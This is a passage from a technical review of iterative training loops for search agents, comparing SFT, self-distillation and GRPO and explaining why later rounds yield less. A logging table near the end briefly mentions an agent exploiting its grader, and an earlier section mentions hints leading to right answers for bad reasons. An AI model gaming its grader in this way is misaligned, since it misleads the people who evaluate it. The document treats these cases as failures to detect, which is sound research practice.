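| Model size | GRPO | Best of ten | Median of ten | Worst of ten | Methods above GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 32.4% | 39.4% | 34.4% | 13.0% | 8 |
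| 4 billion | 45.2% | 45.9% | 43.9% | 42.3% | 1 |
| 9 billion | 46.6% | 48.2% | 45.6% | 43.9% | 3 |

Self-distillation helped the smallest model, where GRPO was weak, and usually hurt the larger two. Only ICSD, which adjusts each token's weight by how reliable the teacher seems there, beat GRPO at every size. It led by 7.0, 0.7 and 0.3 points, and training took 26% to 74% longer. On an online shopping task, the 4-billion-parameter model trained with ICSD completed no purchase goals.

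A good final score could also hide unstable training if the agent is tested with only one way of choosing tokens. With one training method, when the 2-billion-parameter model always chose its most probable next token, it scored 38.0% on the search questions after 70 updates but 1.3% after 100. The same final model scored 33.2% when its choices were slightly random.

Search-E1 isn't among the ten methods. Most of them give the teacher written advice instead of the agent's own successful queries, and they mix the teacher's signal into every RL update instead of alternating the two stages. Zhong and colleagues also trained each agent only once per setting and repeated only the test, eight times, so differences of less than a point mean little. The comparison therefore doesn't refute the Kuaishou team's 1.4-point gain, which was measured over three training runs, but it is a reason to expect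 less from an untested method. Zhong and colleagues counted 47 papers on distillation for agents in 90 days, and when so many groups try similar ideas, some will report gains of a point or two by luck.

### When plain SFT is the sensible choice

SFT is the natural choice for a model that can't yet search. Self-distillation relies on the model making good use of a hint, and an untrained model given a list of queries may still write malformed tool calls or misread the results. Wu and colleagues started with ordinary SFT on about 4,000 correct rollouts from GPT-OSS-120B. After that stage alone, the model scored 11.7% on BrowseComp, three quarters of its score after SSPO. SFT also suits a loop that restarts from the base model each round, for a similar reason. Such a loop could instead use the finished RL model as the teacher and the base model as the student, but neither EvolveSearch nor Search-E1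 tested this.

SFT also works with rollouts from any source, because it needs only their text. This kind of distillation needs the teacher's probabilities for every token, and the teacher and student must share a vocabulary. A developer who has rollouts from a commercial model, or from an older agent whose weights are gone, usually has only the text.

Time and expense matter most when searches are long or billed per query. SFT can reuse saved rollouts without running more searches. In the Search-E1 run with the 3B model, the extra attempts that supplied the hints took 4.9 hours and the distillation stages took 5.5 hours, together about 60% of the total time.

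A builder can read an SFT set and remove bad rollouts before training. In self-distillation, the builder can inspect the hints, but the training targets are probabilities that depend on what the student writes. If the student starts to search less, the cause is harder to find than with SFT.

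## Why later rounds bring less, and what to change

Most of these loops stop after two or three rounds, so there is little evidence about later rounds, and much of that evidence comes from agents that don't search. Some loops gain less each round, some barely improve, and some improve and then get worse. A builder needs to know which is happening, because a loop that has run out of useful questions needs a different fix from one that is making its own model worse.

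### Shrinking gains

The search agents that trained for several rounds mostly show shrinking gains. EvolveSearch's average rose by 1.4 points in its second round and 0.6 in its third. Search-E1's 3B-Instruct model gained 1.3 and 0.6 points in the same rounds.

The Kuaishou team never saw a round lower the score, but they stopped once the gains were smaller than the variation between training runs. The last distillation stage added only 0.3 points, while the standard deviation between runs was 0.6. A builder comparing independent runs with and without such a stage would need about 32 of each for a 0.3-point gain to be two standard errors above zero. When gains are that small, it makes more sense to stop or change the loop than to keep measuring.

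### A flat line on search questions

Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents Through Privileged Retrospective Distillation*, trained an agent for ten rounds on search questions, and on household and school-science tasks in text simulators with no search engine. In each round, the agent attempted 200 tasks once each. A teacher copy of the model then read each finished rollout along with reflections on it, lessons from earlier attempts and up to two similar past rollouts. The agent learned to match the teacher's token probabilities, much as in Search-E1, but with no RL stage and no reward.

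| Task and model size | Before training | After the loop | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household, 8 billion | 62.9% | 76.6% | 75.5% |
| Household, 14 billion | 69.3% | 79.6% | 82.6% |
| Science, 8 billion | 15.6% | 23.4% | – |
| Science, 14 billion | 12.9% | 20.6% | – |
| Search, 8 billion | 35.4% | 37.9% | 37.3% |
| Search, 14 billion | 35.4% | 38.7% | 37.3% |

The search scores varied little over the ten rounds. There was room to improve, since the untrained 14-billion-parameter model scored 41.4% when it could read the teacher's extra material while answering, and 43.6% when it had three attempts and reflected on its mistakes between them. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the material was useful but that training failed to turn it into lasting behaviour.

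Part of the reason may be that it is harder to tell afterward whether a search rollout succeeded. A household simulator reports whether the agent has finished the task. A search agent ends with only its answer and some web text, and a wrong answer can look as complete as a right one. Zhou and colleagues used the simulators' success signals to choose past rollouts as examples for the other two tasks, but for search they could only check whether the retrieved passages supported the answer.

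The ten rounds also used little data, with 200 rollouts each, or 2,000 in total, compared with 128,000 in a single EvolveSearch round. GRPO, trained on the same number of questions, gained only 1.9 points on search. The flat line is therefore good evidence that small rounds without checked answers do little for a search agent, but weak evidence about loops like EvolveSearch.

### Falling scores

The clearest declines come from tasks without search. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *ReSAIL*, trained agents for three cycles of 30 updates on household tasks and a crafting game. They compared rejection sampling fine-tuning with two self-distillation methods, SDPO and OEL, in which the teacher reads a summary of the finished rollout. The scores below average six combinations of model size and test set:

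| Method | Cycle 1 | Cycle 2 | Cycle 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejection sampling fine-tuning | 53.1% | 54.2% | 53.4% |
| SDPO | 60.1% | 61.2% | 54.2% |
| OEL | 61.0% | 59.0% | 46.8% |

The untrained models averaged 51.9%. Rejection sampling fine-tuning, the closest of the three methods to EvolveSearch's SFT stage, hardly improved on that and then stayed nearly flat. OEL ended below its own first-cycle score in all six combinations, and SDPO did in five. OEL's worst fall was from 66.7% to 41.4%, below its starting model's 57.0%. *ReSAIL* reports only the variation between repeated tests, not between training runs, but a 25-point fall is too large to dismiss as noise.

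### How much one round can harvest

Filtering can only select what the model already sometimes does. If the agent answers a question correctly with probability $p$ on each attempt and makes $n$ independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

A round can collect correct rollouts only from questions that the agent answers correctly at least once in $n$ attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p=0.01$ and $n=16$, the chance of at least one correct answer is about 15%. Out of 1,000 such questions, about 149 would supply a correct rollout for the pool, and the other 851 would contribute nothing to SFT or GRPO.

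GRPO also learns nothing when every attempt succeeds, so the chance that a question provides a training signal is $1-(1-p)^n-p^n$. For 16 attempts:

| Success rate per attempt | At least one correct rollout | Mixed results, so GRPO can learn |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| 1% | 15% | 15% |
| 10% | 81% | 81% |
| 50% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 90% | over 99.9% | 81% |
| 99% | over 99.9% | 15% |

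This explains much of why later rounds bring less. Early on, many questions have middling success rates, and the agent can learn from nearly all of them through RL. As the agent improves, those questions move towards the bottom of the table. They still add many correct rollouts to the pool, but the agent learns little from them because it already succeeds almost every time. It would learn more from the questions at the top, but those rarely produce a correct rollout.

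Making more attempts at each question has limited benefit. At a 1% success rate, doubling the attempts from 16 to 32 raises the chance of at least one success to 28%, and reaching 50% takes 69 attempts. In *Search-E1*, five attempts per question produced at least one correct rollout for 62% of the questions. Ten attempts raised this to 71%, compared with the 86% expected if all the questions had been equally hard, so the success rate on many of the remaining questions must have been close to zero. Going from five to ten attempts made the whole run 42% longer and added only 0.2 points to the final score.

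The same arithmetic applies to the grader's mistakes. If the agent can never answer a question but the grader passes 1% of wrong answers, there is a 15% chance that at least one of its attempts is wrongly accepted. Anyone who spends many attempts on questions the agent never solves should check the few apparent successes with something other than the grader.

The ceiling applies to one round, not the whole loop, because training on some questions can raise the success rate on others. Search-E1's agent failed all five attempts on 38% of questions after the first RL stage and on 27% after the third.

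A builder can also give the model some help where it never succeeds. Wu, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Steer, Don't Tell*, did this in mathematics. They took 197 problems that an 8-billion-parameter model had failed in all of 64 attempts after its RL gains had stopped. Their method repairs a failed attempt as follows:

1. The model compares the attempt with the reference solution and writes a hint about the error, without giving the answer.
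2. The method finds the places where the hint most changes the model's next-token probabilities, picks one of them and deletes everything after it.
3. The model continues from there with the hint, but may use only tokens to which it would have given a probability above 2% without the hint.
4. If the new attempt also fails, the process repeats, up to four times.

This produced correct solutions to 147 of the 197 problems. After SFT on them and more RL, the model averaged 66.8% on three competition sets, compared with 61.9% for RL alone. (Both figures come from the checkpoint that scored best on those same sets, so they are somewhat flattering.)

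The restriction on tokens matters because hints make it easy to reach a right answer for a bad reason. Without the restriction, the model solved 93% of the problems after one round of hints, up from 32% with it. But its solutions also contained an average of 25 phrases that revealed the hidden help, compared with 0.02 under the restriction. In search, the same restriction would probably stop an agent from naming an entity it had not yet found. That would be a useful safeguard for hints like DeepSearch-World's, but it has yet to be tested in search.

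### Lost variety

A training stage that improves the agent can make the next stage less effective. If SFT or distillation makes the agent rely too heavily on the same few queries, its attempts become nearly identical, and GRPO has few differences to learn from.

The Kuaishou team measured this in the second distillation stage of Search-E1. They saved a checkpoint every 20 updates and started an otherwise identical RL stage from each one. The last column gives the final average on the seven test sets for complete runs whose entropy rule chose that checkpoint:

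| Distillation updates | Entropy kept | Different first queries in 5 rollouts | Score at once | After the next RL stage | Final average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 95% | 3.61 | 0.431 | 0.434 | 0.435 |
| 40 | 91% | 3.45 | 0.433 | 0.436 | 0.438 |
| 60 | 86% | 3.28 | 0.434 | 0.437 | 0.440 |
| 80 | 78% | 2.90 | 0.436 | 0.435 | 0.437 |
| 100 | 69% | 2.44 | 0.438 | 0.432 | 0.434 |

The checkpoint with the highest immediate score was the worst one to carry forward. The team therefore considers only checkpoints that keep at least 85% of the entropy from the start of the stage, and chooses the highest-scoring of these.

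The differences in score are small. The immediate and next-stage scores come from 1,000 validation questions, so the drop from 0.437 to 0.432 is five questions. The gain in the final average, from 0.434 to 0.440, is about one standard deviation between training runs. The explanation is believable because the loss of variety is large and steady, with the number of different first queries falling by a third over the stage. The rule also adds little time, since choosing the checkpoints took 0.3 of the run's 17.4 hours.

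Losing variety is a bigger risk for loops that continue from the latest weights than for EvolveSearch, which restarts from the base model each round. Builders who continue with SFT have good reason to watch for this closely, because SFT reduced entropy faster than distillation did in the Search-E1 comparison.

But high entropy doesn't guarantee progress. In the 700-update GRPO control, the score fell after its peak even though the model still had 93% of the entropy it had after 200 updates. Either something other than lost entropy caused the drop, or it was noise.

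### Questions the agent always gets right

As an agent improves, it spends more of its attempts on questions that can't teach it anything through GRPO. The Kuaishou team counted the results of five attempts at each question after every RL stage:

| Round | Never right | Sometimes right | Always right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38% | 44% | 18% |
| 2 | 31% | 46% | 23% |
| 3 | 27% | 47% | 26% |

Removing the questions in the last column before the next RL stage gave a final score of 0.440, compared with 0.432 with every question kept. Removing more lowered the score to 0.431 when only the questions with mixed results remained, and to 0.426 when only the complete failures remained. Questions that the agent never answers in one round may become answerable in a later one, so they are worth keeping.

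Removing solved questions probably doesn't account for the whole 0.8-point gain by itself. The pool had about 170,000 questions, and the first round removed only 9,216. If each later round drew questions at random, keeping the solved ones would have wasted about 5% of the second round and 9% of the third. That seems too little to produce such a gain, and the standard deviation between runs was 0.6 points. If the training program went through the questions in a similar order each time, it would have repeated the solved ones much more often, and removing them would have mattered more. Removing solved questions should certainly help when the agent trains repeatedly on a small pool.

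EvolveSearch never reuses a question, so it can't benefit from this rule and needs to screen new questions in advance. *Qwen-CUA* (2026) describes this kind of screening for an agent that operates a computer. The developers run eight trial rollouts of each candidate RL task and keep the task if between one and seven succeed. Doing the same for 8,000 search questions would take 64,000 rollouts, half as many as an EvolveSearch RL stage. Running fewer trials per question would take less compute but would discard more questions that are hard yet solvable.

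*Evolving Rollouts* uses the uninformative groups instead of avoiding them. It turns the rollouts into written lessons that the agent can look up during later attempts. A group of 16 failures has no effect on the GRPO update, but a note on why they failed might still improve the next search. With this method, an 8-billion-parameter agent scored higher than a 30-billion-parameter model on the average of three benchmarks, though that comparison doesn't show how much the lessons added.

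### Questions that never get harder

Removing solved questions only delays the decline in gains if the new questions are just as easy. EvolveSearch splits the same data into ten equal shares, so its later questions are no harder than its earlier ones.

Some search agents of 2026 get harder questions from a proposer, a question-writing model like the one in Dr. Zero. In *Knowledge-Graph Paths as Intermediate Supervision for Self-Evolving Search Agents* (2026), the proposer gets a higher reward when fewer of the agent's attempts succeed, and its questions became steadily harder during training. It must build each question from linked facts in a knowledge graph, which makes it less likely to get that reward by writing unanswerable questions. This safeguard matters because wrong reference answers spread quickly in Dr. Zero, which has no such safeguard.

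The agent's training reward fell in the later stages of this experiment, partly because the questions had become harder. A builder who looked only at that reward could mistake progress for decline, so builders should use the agent's score on a fixed set of questions to decide whether to continue.

A question can also be hard for a bad reason, such as vague wording. *Autodata* (2026), which covers questions about computer-science papers rather than search, tests for this by giving each question to a weak solver and a strong one. An agent rewrote the questions until they separated the two solvers. The weak solver's average score fell from 0.677 to 0.458, while the strong solver's rose from 0.696 to 0.772. Vague questions would have lowered both scores. In a search loop, the weak solver could be the current agent, and the strong solver the same agent allowed many more searches or given the intermediate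 answers.

Agents that operate graphical interfaces also rely on new tasks. *UI-Voyager* (2026) describes a rejection sampling loop that generates new tasks in every round to prevent overfitting, and Qwen-CUA's developers collect extra data for the kinds of application where the current model is weak.

None of these experiments compares the same search loop with questions of constant difficulty and with questions of rising difficulty. The closest test is GLM-4.5's experiment in mathematics. Harder questions are probably the right remedy for a search agent that solves nearly every question it is given, but how much they would help is unknown.

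### Rollouts that suit only the model that wrote them

An agent can improve from round to round without its rollouts becoming better training data. Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SEEA-R1*, tested this with an agent that does household tasks from images, again without search. They collected the agent's data after each training iteration and kept the examples with a positive advantage. They then fine-tuned the agent's starting model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, on each iteration's data separately.

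The agent's own success rate rose over the iterations, but the fixed model's results did not rise steadily with it. The fixed model completed about 24.7% of the tasks after training on data from iteration 3, 16.4% with iteration 4, 17.9% with iteration 5 and 26.8% with iteration 7, and then did worse with iterations 8 to 10. Tian and colleagues suggest that the data became increasingly tailored to the agent's current abilities. A skilled agent may take shortcuts that work only if a model can already predict what it will find, and a less skilled model that copies them fails.

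Chance could produce most of this variation. The test has 134 tasks, so each result has a standard error of about 3.5 points, and the gap between the highest and lowest results is only about twice the standard error of the difference between two results. But if the later data had been steadily better, the results should have shown some upward trend, and they didn't.

This matters for EvolveSearch, which also fine-tunes the original model on rollouts from a much better one. The evidence from search is more encouraging. In Aksitov et al., a small model trained on second-generation rollouts scored 9 points higher than one trained on the same amount of first-generation data. Search-E1 reached a final score of 0.440 with new successful queries each round, and 0.430 when it reused those from the first round. The model in Search-E1 learned from queries it had written itself, so they were less likely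 to be unsuitable for it.

To fix this, the builder can repeat Tian and colleagues' test after each round by fine-tuning the base model on 2,000 new rollouts and, separately, on 2,000 from the previous round, then comparing the two resulting models on held-out questions. With EvolveSearch's settings, the extra SFT would take negligible compute next to the RL stage. If the new rollouts don't produce a better model, the builder can mix in older ones, prefer rollouts with more explicit reasoning, or fine-tune the latest model instead of the base model, since the new rollouts suit it better.

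### A teacher that gets worse

In self-distillation, the student from one round becomes the teacher in the next. A teacher has to use hints well, but the student never practises this in training because it always works without them. Both roles use the same weights, so each update that improves the student can also make the model a worse teacher in the next round.

Jin, Xu and colleagues tested successive models on the same household tasks with the same hints. In one version of OEL, the model completed 61.5% of the tasks after the first cycle and 44.8% after the third. The hints had not changed, so the model must have become worse at using them.

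Their remedy, ReSAIL, adds two things to self-distillation. It first measures how much the hint changes the teacher's predictions at each step, and trains the student only on the 5% of steps where the change is greatest, with equal weight for each rollout that has any such steps. It also adds a retention loss:

$$L=L_{\text{distil}}+0.5\,L_{\text{retain}},\qquad L_{\text{retain}}=\text{average of } D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_S(\cdot\mid h,c)\,\|\,\pi_T(\cdot\mid h,c)\big)$$

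Here $h$ is the rollout's history and $c$ is the hint. $\pi_S$ and $\pi_T$ are the token probabilities of the student and the frozen teacher, and $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how much they differ. The student thus learns to act well without the hint while keeping the teacher's way of acting with it.

The two parts do different jobs, as the results for a 4-billion-parameter model on unfamiliar household tasks show:

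| Version of OEL | Cycle 1 | Cycle 2 | Cycle 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 47.1% | 46.1% | 38.5% |
| With selected steps only | 61.5% | 56.5% | 37.8% |
| With the retention loss only | 49.0% | 49.7% | 53.9% |
| With all of ReSAIL | 57.3% | 63.5% | 67.2% |

Selecting steps gives a large early gain that disappears by the third cycle. Retention adds little at first but prevents the decline. Across all six combinations of model and test set, the full method raised OEL's third-cycle average from 46.8% to 73.4% and SDPO's from 54.2% to 72.4%. The full method took 23% more computation than OEL in the one set-up that was timed.

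The explanation about hints may be incomplete, though. Preserving the student's predictions without hints instead gave 65.9% in the third cycle, almost as good as the 67.2% with the proper retention loss. Much of the benefit may come from limiting how far the model drifts in one cycle.

Zhou and colleagues saw a sharper collapse and found a simpler remedy. On household tasks, they updated the teacher to the newest student after every round. The agent's success rate climbed to 80.3% in round 7, then dropped to 76.2%, 39.4% and finally 0.0% in round 10. When they kept the original model as the teacher throughout, the success rate never collapsed, but it never passed 68.2% either. Their remedy is to keep updating the teacher until the score drops, then use the best checkpoint as the teacher from then on. They ran each version only once, on tasks without search, but the results show how a short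 experiment can mislead, since the version that later failed completely was ahead after seven rounds.

The hints themselves should still change. After three rounds, Zhou and colleagues' agent reached 67.9% on unfamiliar household tasks when they refreshed the lessons and past rollouts, compared with 59.7% when they kept those from the first round.

Search-E1 also turns each new model into the next teacher, and its score rose in every stage, but it ran for three rounds at most. EvolveSearch has no teacher, so it can't have this problem. In a longer distillation loop, it would be sensible to test every new teacher on a fixed set of questions with saved queries before using it.

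### What to log each round

Several causes can occur at once, and you can't tell from a falling score which ones are present. The signs below are starting points for investigating. The 85% limit comes from a single system and may need adjusting for others.

| What to log | Sign | Likely meaning | What to try |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on fixed held-out questions, over repeated runs | The gain is smaller than the variation between runs | Saturation, or a gain too small to detect | Stop, or change the questions before adding rounds |
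| Share of questions the agent always gets right | It rises each round | Solved or easy questions are using up the attempts | Remove solved questions, screen new ones and raise the difficulty |
| Share of questions the agent never gets right | It stays high | Success rates are too low for the number of attempts | Use intermediate difficulty or carefully limited hints |
| Policy entropy and number of different first queries | Entropy falls below about 85% of its value at the start of the stage | SFT or distillation has gone on too long | Pass on an earlier checkpoint |
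| Training reward beside the held-out score | The reward falls while the held-out score rises | The questions are getting harder | Continue |
| Training reward beside an independent judge's score | Only the reward rises | The agent is exploiting the grader, or the reference answers are wrong | Check a sample by hand and replace the grader or the questions |
| Searches per question and share that return the answer | The number rises but the share falls | The filter favours unnecessary searches | Choose rollouts of typical length |
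| Accuracy on training questions with search switched off | It rises each round | The agent is memorising answers | Use new questions and remove rollouts that lack evidence |
| Base model's score after SFT on equal samples of old and new rollouts | The new sample is no better | The rollouts suit only the model that wrote them | Mix in older rollouts or continue from the latest model |
| Teacher's score on fixed questions with fixed hints | It falls | The teacher is losing the ability to use hints | Freeze the best teacher or add a retention loss |
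| Score of an RL-only control | It matches the loop's score | Feeding the rollouts back adds nothing | Drop that stage and spend the compute on RL |
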